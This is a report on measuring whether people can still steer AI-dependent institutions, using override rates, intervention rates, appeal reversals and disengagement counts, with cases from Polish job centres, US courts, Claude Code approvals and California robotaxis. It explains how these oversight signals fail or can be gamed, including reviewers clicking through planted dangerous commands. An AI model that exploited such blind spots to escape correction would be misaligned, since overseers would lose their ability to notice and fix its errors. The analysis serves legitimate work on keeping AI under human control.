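# Observable proxies for human steering capacity in AI-dependent institutions

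## What steering capacity is and why it is measured indirectly

An AI-dependent institution is an organisation that could not do its ordinary work at its current volume or quality without AI systems. A hospital, bank or government office usually becomes one gradually. An AI tool first helps staff with a task, then does most of it, and after some years the organisation no longer employs enough people to do the work without it.

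Steering capacity is the ability of the people responsible for an institution to notice what its AI-run processes do, decide on a change, and make the change take effect. Managers who can't do all three lack steering capacity. For example, they may see a problem and agree on a remedy but be unable to get it into the running system, or they may be free to change the system but never learn what is going wrong.

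Institutions might lose this ability gradually, without anyone noticing. Nobody can measure steering capacity directly, so anyone watching for the loss needs a proxy, which is something they can observe and record in its place. Showing change requires a time series, meaning measurements of the same proxy, by the same rule, at successive times. There are five main candidate proxies.

- The override rate is the share of AI proposals that human reviewers reject or alter before the proposals take effect.
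- The intervention rate is how often people stop, redirect or take over an AI-run process already in motion.
- The share of decisions with meaningful review counts only review by a person with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different decision (the law has its own versions of this test).
- Correction time runs from an AI-caused error to its repair, including the time before anyone notices the error.
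- Policy response is the size and speed of the change in an AI-run process after the responsible people change its instructions.

The example throughout is an invented benefits agency whose AI system proposes 100,000 decisions a month, such as granting a claim, refusing one or asking for another payslip. Twenty reviewers, each working 150 hours a month, may approve, alter or reject any proposal. Together they have 3,000 hours, or 1.8 minutes per decision if they do nothing else. The agency depends heavily on the AI. If deciding a claim from scratch took a caseworker half an hour, the twenty reviewers could handle 6,000 claims a month, and the agency would need more than 330 caseworkers to keep up.

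### Authority, accuracy and use

On paper, the twenty reviewers control every decision, because none goes out against their will. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and traced real authority to who holds the information. They examined overload and urgency, among other conditions, as sources of a subordinate's real authority. Their subordinates are human, but the analysis also applies here, because a reviewer with 1.8 minutes per claim is an overloaded superior and the AI system has most of the information.

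Formal authority is therefore only one part of steering capacity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside skill, willingness to act, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with other overseers. The paper treats whether a workable intervention exists as a separate question. It warns that when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, the result is an illusion of control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of AI agents, recommends that evaluators record detection, quality of intervention, time, mental load and recovery, in addition to whether an approval button exists.

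Capacity can also fall while authority stays the same. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the vigilance, critical judgement and domain skill that oversight requires. The evidence they gather mostly concerns individual users and operators, so it makes institution-wide decline plausible but does not measure it.

Steering capacity is also distinct from the AI's accuracy. Suppose the agency's system gets 99.5% of claims right under the current rules. Claimants are well served, but if a minister wants a different rule on savings, there may be nobody left at the agency who knows how to put it into effect. In other cases, the system is mediocre but staff reliably find and repair its mistakes. High accuracy can even reduce steering capacity, because it is the obvious argument for employing fewer reviewers.

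Steering capacity is hardest to distinguish from its use. A fire brigade in a town without fires has a capacity it does not exercise. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes the political theorist Keith Dowding, who calls an actor's power a disposition. An actor's luck varies with what other people happen to want, but the actor's power does not, so assessing it requires asking what would happen if preferences changed. A reviewer who approves a hundred proposals in a row may have full capacity or none, depending on what she would have done had the fortieth been wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for people who talk to AI assistants. Someone who lets an assistant draft a public comment that misstates her position has lost something on that occasion, but she can still write her own comment next time.

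Infrequent intervention may be a sign of good design. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), the goal is for users to keep the power to step in without having to do so often or monitor the system in detail.

Unused capacity does not necessarily keep, however. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, defines capacity as an institution's ability to contest and modify AI recommendations, and models its decline as

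C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αU(t)).

Here C is capacity, D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U equals 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The rates δ and α set the yearly loss from delegation and disuse. With Sahoo's baseline values of 0.08 and 0.09, an institution that delegates everything and never exercises its judgement loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and more than half within four years. Sahoo takes these rates from work on outsourcing, privatisation, skill loss and reliance on AI, not from any government that AI runs, so the numbers deserve little weight. The form of the equation is more useful. Under it, an institution can rarely use its capacity and still have all of it today, but lose some later through disuse. This makes a falling rate of human action hard to interpret.

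Steering capacity is measured through proxies because it concerns what would happen if people tried to change something, and most of the time they are not trying. Counting their resources, such as staff, hours and stop buttons, risks what the philosopher Peter Morriss called the "vehicle fallacy", the reduction of power to resources. Dowding replies that this is no fallacy if the resources are measured in the right way, but a headcount alone is plainly not enough. Whether twenty reviewers suffice depends on how many claims they handle, and they would be ample for 2,000 a month. Steering capacity also has no agreed unit. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat society's capacity to control AI as a quantity that can grow more slowly than AI capability, and concede that neither has an accepted scale. They think separate measures may be more informative than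 one score, because oversight, contestable authority and the ability to recover can move in different directions.

### Three levels of steering

People can steer an institution by changing a single decision, a process while it runs, or the policy the process follows.

| Level | Example in the benefits agency | Series that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Single case | A reviewer turns a proposed refusal into an award | Override rate; share of decisions with meaningful review; correction time for isolated errors |
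| Running process | A supervisor suspends automatic refusals for self-employed claimants | Intervention rate; correction time for repeated errors |
| Institution's policy | The minister changes how the agency counts savings | Policy response |

Strong steering at one level is weak evidence of strong steering at another. If the reviewers correct the same mistake 500 times a month and nobody manages to remove its cause, the agency steers individual cases well but steers the overall process badly. Part of the reason is that people at different levels see different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a user who approves an agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in one of its steps.

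Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers, but they define the layers differently. Their real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. The difference matters most at the top layer, because compliance means following existing rules, whereas steering at the policy level means being able to give the system new ones. An agency could therefore apply its existing rules perfectly but be unable to adopt new ones.

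The relative importance of the levels is open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that as automation spreads, human agency may rest less on approving each action and more on authority over objectives, operating limits and procedures for intervening. If they are right, the agency could review far fewer cases and still be well steered, and policy response would be the more important series to track. But people who no longer see cases may not know which policies need changing.

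### Where the question comes from

The demand for such measurements grew out of a broader argument about society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper holds that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, people could lose influence over these systems without any sudden takeover, and the loss could become irreversible. The paper calls for ways to detect and quantify this loss, but notes that this is difficult because many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against.

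Their proposed metrics cover the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content humans create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become. The political metrics include the complexity of legislation (as a proxy for whether humans can understand it), AI's role in legal processes and policymaking, and how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

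Most of these metrics, which Kulveit and colleagues propose without data, track how much AI does rather than how much people could still change. AI could make most of a company's decisions while the board kept a working power to reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues are aware of this gap, and their open research questions include how to distinguish AI that augments human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, and at what thresholds that influence is critically compromised. Of their metrics, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes closest to steering capacity, and is in effect the policy response of a whole state. They also call for similar metrics in narrower systems such as research and education, and measuring a single agency would narrow the scope further.

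In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, caused by a single superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller AI-caused disruptions compound while society becomes less able to correct itself. Negative feedback is a response that pushes a system back towards its earlier state. In the benefits agency, this happens when a claimant complains, a reviewer finds the fault and a technician removes it. Kasirzadeh leaves open the related question of which early signs would show that a system is nearing the point where such feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. In response to the objection that slow, interconnected risks are too complex to track, Kasirzadeh argues that complexity is a reason to build monitoring sector by sector, as financial regulators do for systemic risk, but admits that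 this monitoring still needs much development.

Ecologists and climate scientists have tools that look suited to this question, called resilience indicators. These are statistics computed from a time series to estimate how well a system recovers from disturbances. Some rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of some systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

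*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might reveal disempowerment in military systems before the worst effects arrive. Sahoo lists five observable signs of eroding capacity in government: a widening gap between the speed of human decisions and that of AI recommendations, shorter tenure among experts in prevention, institutions less able to coordinate without AI, fewer human challenges to AI recommendations, and policy drifting towards aims that no constituency endorsed. The fourth sign is closely related to a falling override rate. None of the five has been tested yet, and Sahoo leaves that to future work.

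### Four premises

Suppose the agency's override rate falls from 4% to 2% in two years. Sahoo would interpret this as the reviewers losing some of their capacity. Inferring a loss of capacity from this or any of the other series requires four premises.

1. The series moves with capacity. A reviewer who loses the skill to spot a wrong refusal should override less often, which makes the premise plausible here. It is less plausible for intervention rates, where few interventions may be what the designers intended. Nobody can settle the matter from the series alone. It takes some independent measure of capacity, at least now and then, to compare the series with.

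2. Its other causes can be separated. The fall from 4% to 2% is exactly what would happen if the AI's error rate halved from 5% to 2.5% while reviewers went on catching four wrong proposals in five and never rejected a correct one. It is also what would happen if the error rate stayed at 5% and reviewers now caught only two in five. The first history is good news and the second is alarming, and the override rate is identical in both. Sharma and colleagues met the same problem in real data. In conversations on which users of the Claude assistant had sent feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, they found a rising share with the potential to disempower the user. They could not say why, since the mix of people sending feedback may have changed, or users' trust in AI.

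3. Recording does not distort it. Reviewers who know that managers count overrides can alter trivial details to look diligent. If managers count cleared cases instead, reviewers have a reason to wave proposals through; Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Sahoo describes a further risk, under the name "legitimacy laundering": a public register of challenges may reassure everyone that humans are in charge although almost no challenge succeeds.

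4. It moves early enough to act on. If the agency needs eighteen months to recruit and train reviewers, a warning that comes six months before the last competent ones leave is of little help. How early is early enough depends on where the threshold lies, and nobody knows. In Sahoo's model the point beyond which recovery becomes infeasible arrives after 8 to 12 years under the fastest assumed erosion and after 40 to 50 under the slowest. Correction time has a particular weakness here, because nobody can record how long an error lasted until somebody has found it.

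## How often reviewers override the AI

The override rate is the easiest of the five series to collect, because any system that sends proposals to a person for approval can log each decision. The rate depends heavily on which proposals are counted.

Suppose the benefits agency sends out 60,000 of its 100,000 monthly proposals without review because they look simple. Reviewers open the other 40,000 and override 2,000, which is 2% of all proposals but 5% of those reviewed. The reviewed proposals include all 10,000 that would refuse or cut a benefit, and reviewers override 1,200 of these. The override rate for consequential proposals, meaning those that would do serious harm if wrong, is therefore 12%. A year later, the agency sends out 80,000 proposals without review, and reviewers override 1,000 of the remaining 20,000. The override rate has fallen from 2% to 1% of all proposals but is still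 5% of those reviewed.

The override rate over all proposals shows how much reviewers change what the agency does, while the rate over reviewed proposals shows how often they override the AI when they review its work. The rate over consequential proposals is the most relevant to harm, but it depends on someone's definition of "consequential", which may change. The agency also needs a rule for what counts as an override. Correcting the spelling of a street name and turning a refusal into an award both alter a proposal, and if the agency counts them alike, most of the overrides it records may be corrections of typing errors.

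An override changes a decision before it takes effect, whereas a reversal on appeal comes afterwards. If a reviewer overrides a wrong refusal in March, the claimant loses nothing. If the refusal goes out and she wins an appeal in June, she has gone three months without the money. An appeal also happens only if she knows she can appeal and chooses to.

### The arithmetic of the rate

Let e be the AI's error rate, meaning the share of its proposals that are wrong. Let h be the hit rate, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, and f the false override rate, the share of correct proposals that they reject. Reviewers then override a share e·h of all proposals because they caught an error, and a share (1 − e)·f by mistake. Together,

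override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f.

The three quantities have to refer to the same set of proposals as the rate. In the example below, the reviewers look at all 100,000 proposals.

| | At the start | The AI improves | The reviewers weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Hit rate (h) | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Override rate | 9.8% | 4.34% | 4.35% |
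| Wrong proposals that pass, per month | 2,000 | 600 | 7,000 |
| Correct proposals rejected, per month | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,350 |

As with the earlier fall from 4% to 2%, someone reading the log can't tell the two histories apart. It would show 4,340 overrides a month in the first and 4,350 in the second, although the number of wrong proposals that get through drops to 600 in one and rises to 7,000 in the other.

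To tell whether the AI has improved or the reviewers have weakened, a manager should re-check approvals rather than overrides. A random sample of 500 approved proposals would contain about three errors if the AI had improved and about 37 if the reviewers had weakened. Re-checking overrides would make the weakened reviewers look better, because 69% of their overrides are justified (3,000 of 4,350), compared with 55% when the AI improves (2,400 of 4,340). At half an hour per claim, checking the approvals would take 250 hours a month, a twelfth of the reviewers' time. It also requires people who can decide a claim without the AI, and AI-dependent institutions tend to run out of such people.

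The equation also implies that if h and f are equal, the override rate equals f whatever the AI's error rate is. Such reviewers override without regard to whether the proposal is wrong, so their override rate contains no information about the AI. This seems to happen for some kinds of error. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system built to reduce bias, and others received them from a system without that feature. The professionals did not tend to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones.

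The other consequence is that reviewers can lower accuracy overall. If every override of a wrong proposal produces a right decision, and every override of a right one spoils it, reviewers improve accuracy only when e·h, the share of decisions they repair, is greater than (1 − e)·f, the share they spoil. With h at 80% and f at 2%, the break-even error rate is f/(h + f), or about 2.4%. If the AI errs less often than that, these same competent reviewers would spoil more decisions than they repaired. Experiments have found people lowering accuracy in this way. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen in which participants who received algorithmic recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Such results give institutions a legitimate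 reason to discourage overrides. But they concern accuracy under the present rules, and a reviewer who lowers accuracy slightly today may still be needed when the rules change.

### Polish job centres

The best-documented case of very rare overrides comes from Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. The algorithm combined eight facts from the register with the answers to sixteen questions an adviser asked at interview. People in the second group could get most kinds of support, and people in the third could get very little. Advisers could change the proposed group if they entered a reason, but unemployed people could not contest the group they were given.

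In the first half-year, advisers accepted the algorithm's result in 99.4% of cases, according to ministry data reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"). Of the advisers, 51.7% never changed a result, and in 32% of the offices no adviser changed one.

In its statistical reports, the ministry proposed treating each correction as a sign that the tool had measured someone wrongly. Because staff had corrected only 0.58% of cases, the ministry accepted their agreement in place of a proper validity test. In effect, it used the override rate to estimate e and assumed that h was high. It acknowledged in the same reports that staff avoided making corrections.

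In a 2019 survey, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one randomly chosen adviser in each of 190 offices what they did when a result seemed wrong. 18% always corrected it, 40% usually did, 9% did about half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% never changed it. So a third usually or always kept results they thought were wrong. The hit rate therefore depends on both noticing an error and acting on it, and an override log can't separate the two. Training in spotting errors would do little for advisers who already notice them but don't correct them.

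Advisers had ordinary reasons not to override the software. *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas for AlgorithmWatch, mentions lack of time and fear of repercussions if a supervisor later questioned the decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The software also recorded each override, which *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, describes as an example of staff monitoring. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, groups the influences on advisers' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and contrasts these with the mental limitations that earlier research focused on.

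The algorithm is unlikely to have been right 99% of the time. In the 2019 survey, 66% of advisers thought that unemployed people had trouble answering some of the questions, and 61% said that at least half of their interviews involved a situation the list of answers did not cover. In an official evaluation that Niklas cites, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. But nobody can calculate the algorithm's error rate, because it was supposed to measure a person's "employment potential", which its makers never defined consistently or checked against anything observable. Without an agreed right answer, e, h and f have no definite values, so the equation can't be applied.

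The log also missed some of the advisers' influence. Advisers decided which listed answer best matched what the person had said, and 82% reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews. An adviser who wanted a different result could have got it by choosing different answers, and the log would have recorded that result as accepted. It is not known how often this happened.

The 99.4% figure also shouldn't be applied to all five years. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections probably became more common later. The ministry tried to encourage them, partly by adding a list of ready-made reasons that advisers could select. Such a list makes overriding easier, so it could raise the override rate without advisers getting better at judging cases.

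It also matters whose steering the rate is supposed to measure. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) explain in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the ministry had no direct authority over the local offices, and that developing software for them was one of its few means of influence. From the ministry's point of view, an adviser who never overrode the algorithm was carrying out policy. Advisers hardly steered individual cases, but other institutions were still able to remove the whole system. The Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

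### Risk scores in courts and child welfare

Experienced professionals who receive a score as advice depart from it far more often. *Man and machine* reports that judges who were shown the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their 30% departure rate is fifty times the early Polish rate, but that doesn't mean they had fifty times the steering capacity.

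Judges can agree with an algorithm without being influenced by it, since they often reach the decision it recommends without seeing its score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a judge received the score and recommendation in randomly selected cases but not in the rest. The difference between the two groups of cases shows how this information changed the judge's decisions. An ordinary override log has no such comparison group.

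Overrides also differ in quality. A 2025 study of 62 judges, summarised in *Man and machine*, found that some outperformed the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers collected more information from case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Training a model with this information made it better at predicting the good judges' decisions and worse at predicting the weak judges' decisions, which suggests that the good judges were using relevant facts the algorithm lacked. The weak judges were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, though this was a poor predictor of misbehaviour before trial. With only 62 judges the finding is suggestive at best, but it illustrates how two people could override equally often with very different results.

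An average override rate can also hide who benefits. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was meant to reform bail, but racial disparities in release grew and the total number of releases did not rise. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, but their overrides also prevented harm, because following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences.

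*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains that the supreme courts of Indiana (2010) and Wisconsin (2016) accepted risk scores in sentencing on the ground that judges keep the discretion to override them. An override rate can show that judges use this discretion, but Kentucky's experience is a reason not to assume that they use it well.

Child-welfare offices provide more direct evidence of what reviewers do when the AI is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool combines hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a single risk score, and guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studies the workers' decisions when the tool had shown them erroneous scores, and argues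 for keeping humans in the loop. In cases like this, researchers know which scores were wrong, so they can measure how often reviewers catch errors, which an override log never contains.

Elsewhere the staff barely used the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. They explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and lacked context. The researchers found no principled resistance to algorithms. An office like this isn't AI-dependent, so departures from the score show staff doing the work themselves with little use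 of the AI, rather than correcting it.

### Drug warnings and coding prompts

A high override rate can also mean that the proposals are poor. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may interact with another or a dose looks too high, and the doctor can dismiss the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of every 1,000 warnings are unnecessary. A careful doctor who dismisses 95% of the unnecessary warnings and 10% of the necessary ones has an override rate of 86.5%. A doctor who dismisses 86.5% of warnings without reading them has the same rate, but dismisses about 87 necessary warnings instead of 10. The hospital can lower the rate by removing unnecessary warnings, without changing either doctor's judgement.

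The hit rate also depends on the AI's advice, not just the doctor's skill, because the advice can change what the doctor sees. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, whatever the radiologist's experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for described patients, and were less accurate when given a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A hospital that estimates h from its doctors' unaided performance will therefore probably overestimate it.

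The most recent large set of override figures comes from software development. In Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, the Claude model writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rejection rate for single commands.

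Part of the gap must come from differences in what reviewers are asked to approve. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so there is little to reject. A plan can be unwelcome in many more ways, and sending one back is a normal way to explain what you want. The 97% alone doesn't establish that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign of this, because attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, most of which testers approved, is much better evidence. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which is a reason to read its interpretation with some care.

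These figures also have a denominator problem, because the 97% covers only the prompts that people still saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, with manual approval returning mainly after repeated blocks, so any later approval rate will cover a different set of prompts.

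If users concentrate on reviewing plans, a 3% rejection rate for commands might reflect a sensible division of labour, though nobody would then be reading the individual steps.

### Reversals on appeal

Appeals seem to offer a way around the problem, since they add a second judgement after a decision is issued. In the benefits agency, they would distinguish the two histories. The agency starts with 3,800 wrong decisions a month, counting both the AI errors that reviewers miss and the correct proposals that they wrongly change. That number falls to 2,540 if the AI improves and rises to 8,350 if the reviewers weaken. If one wrong decision in ten led to a successful appeal, monthly reversals would fall from 380 to 254 in the first history and rise to 835 in the second.

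The number of successful appeals can indicate how many decisions were wrong only if a steady share of wrong decisions is reversed on appeal, and there is little reason to expect that. People appeal when they stand to gain, know how to do it and think they might win, so a claimant who wrongly receives a benefit won't appeal. Most published figures are even harder to use because they give the percentage of appeals that succeeded rather than the number of reversals.

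The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to contest moderation decisions. Since the law began to apply, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also turn to independent dispute bodies, which in the first half of 2025 overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission's figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones, so neither percentage is an error rate for AI.

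The overturn rate at Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, depends heavily on which cases are counted. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 gives 1,714 platform decisions overturned and 1,193 upheld after its staff had seen the content, an overturn rate of 59%. In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, and the Centre found for the user by default. With these included, users won 88% of cases. The Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave content up, 52% of decisions to remove it, and 35% of the fewer than 150 account suspensions it could review. If suspensions make up a larger share of next year's reviewable cases, the overall rate will probably fall even if the platforms change nothing. The Centre's decisions aren't binding, and it receives no consistent data on whether platforms carry them out.

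American health insurance has a longer data series. Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, and its insurers require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers 2019 to 2024. The American Hospital Association summarises its main results in *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*. In 2024 insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, a similar share to earlier years.

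The 80.7% success rate applies only to denials that were appealed. Successful appeals amount to 9.3% of all denials, and nobody knows how the 88.5% that went unchallenged would have fared. The share of all denials that would fail on appeal could therefore be anywhere from about 9%, if every unchallenged denial was sound, to about 98%, if none was. People presumably appeal stronger cases more often, which would make 80.7% too high for denials in general, but patients who are too ill or too discouraged to appeal may also have strong cases.

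A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the information available. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that the first request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied. Reversal rates also depend on the rules of the procedure. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and government inspectors have suggested that this makes insurers look harder at the first appeal. Reversal rates also varied among Medicare Advantage insurers, from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

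The difference between 80.7% in 2024 and 67% in 2025 does not show a decline, because the later figure covers only standard requests at six large insurers, weighted by enrolment. The metrics that insurers must report also omit whether AI played any part in a denial. KFF thinks that AI and electronic processing probably help to explain median response times of about a day, but response times don't show which denials an AI system proposed. The share of denials in the series that involved AI is therefore unknown, which limits its use as a measure of how well people correct AI.

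### Does a near-zero override rate show failed oversight?

Critics of automated decisions often treat a very low override rate as proof that human reviewers have no real influence, while defenders reply that a very accurate system would produce the same rate. The equation shows what error rate each side would have to establish. Since e·h can't exceed the override rate, the hit rate can be no higher than the override rate divided by e. In the first months in Poland, the override rate was 0.6%. If the algorithm was wrong in 10% of cases, advisers caught at most 6% of its errors. For them to have caught 80%, it could have been wrong in at most 0.75% of cases.

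Critics of low override rates need evidence that the AI makes more errors than reviewers override, and defenders need evidence that it makes hardly any. In Poland the critics have the better case, mainly because a third of the surveyed advisers admitted that they usually or always left apparent errors alone. The override rate alone would not have been enough to support their case. Defenders can explain Claude Code's 3% override rate by arguing that far fewer than 3% of commands may be dangerous, but that argument does not explain how reviewers handled the planted commands.

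The more accurate the AI, the less its override rate can tell us about the people checking it. Suppose the benefits agency's AI becomes so good that only 0.1% of its proposals are wrong, which is 100 a month. Reviewers with a hit rate of 80% would catch 80 of them, and reviewers with a hit rate of zero would catch none. Meanwhile, a false override rate of 2% would produce about 2,000 mistaken overrides a month. If that rate fell to 1.9%, there would be about 100 fewer overrides, which is more than the difference of 80 between the two groups of reviewers. An institution that explains a low override rate by the AI's accuracy therefore can't also use that rate as evidence that its reviewers could still catch an error.

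A change in the override rate is more informative when the AI's error rate is known to be unchanged. If the agency kept the same version of the system and the same mix of claims for six months while overrides halved, the reviewers' behavior must have changed. That could still be an improvement if the only overrides they stopped making were rejections of correct proposals.

A known jump in the error rate is even more useful. Suppose the minister changes the savings rule on 1 April, and for a month the AI still applies the old rule to 5,000 of the 100,000 claims, all of which it would otherwise have got right. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the override rate should rise by about four percentage points. If it doesn't rise, the AI's accuracy can't be the explanation, because the AI is known to have made 5,000 extra errors that month.

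## How often people stop or take over a running process

When an AI system acts step by step without waiting for approval, reviewers have no proposal to override, so people can correct the system only while it runs. The intervention rate is the number of times they do so divided by exposure, which is how much the system ran while people could have stepped in.

A log that only counts stops can merge four different events. A safety stop halts the process to prevent harm. A routine redirection changes its work for ordinary reasons, such as new priorities. In a takeover, a person does the work instead. Sometimes the AI stops itself to ask for help, which isn't a human intervention, although the answer may redirect it.

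| Event | Benefits agency | Self-driving car | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stop | A supervisor suspends refusals because the AI is misreading payslips | A test driver brakes for a pedestrian | A user halts the agent as it starts deleting files |
| Routine redirection | A supervisor moves housing claims to the front of the queue | A dispatcher sends the car to another depot | A user adds a requirement |
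| Takeover | Caseworkers decide a batch of claims themselves | A test driver steers through roadworks | A user finishes the code by hand |
| AI's own stop | The AI holds a claim and asks which rule applies | The car halts and asks whether a lane is open | The agent asks which of two designs to use |

Safety stops show that people can notice a danger and halt the process. Takeovers show that somebody can still do the work without the AI. Requests for help show only that somebody answers them. Suppose the agency logs 60 stops in a month, made up of 10 safety stops, 20 redirections, 10 takeovers and 20 requests for help. A year later it again logs 60 in a month, made up of 2 safety stops, 18 redirections, no takeovers and 40 requests for help. People started only 20 of the stops, down from 40, and no longer took over any claims.

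The same act can count as both a stop and a takeover, as when a test driver brakes for a pedestrian. So it is better to record the reason for the act and its result separately.

### The unit of exposure

Suppose users interrupt an AI agent in 10% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. If turns last one minute, users interrupt 6 times per hour of agent work. If turns last ten minutes, they interrupt 0.6 times per hour. An institution whose agents moved from one-minute to ten-minute turns could truthfully report either an unchanged intervention rate per turn or a 90% fall in the rate per hour.

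Which figure is more useful depends on what happens in the longer turns. If the agent does ten times as much work in them, people correct each piece of work a tenth as often, but if it is merely slower, they correct the work as often as before. The ideal denominator would be the number of times somebody should have stepped in, but ordinary logs don't contain it. As with overrides, a falling rate could therefore mean that less is going wrong or that people notice less of it.

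### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, starting in 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. The DMV called these events disengagements, and companies also had to describe where and under what conditions they happened. In *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, the journalist Andrew Hawkins called the reports the public's best glimpse into an often opaque process.

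The latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The figures below are for three companies that together drove about half of those miles. They come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

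| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

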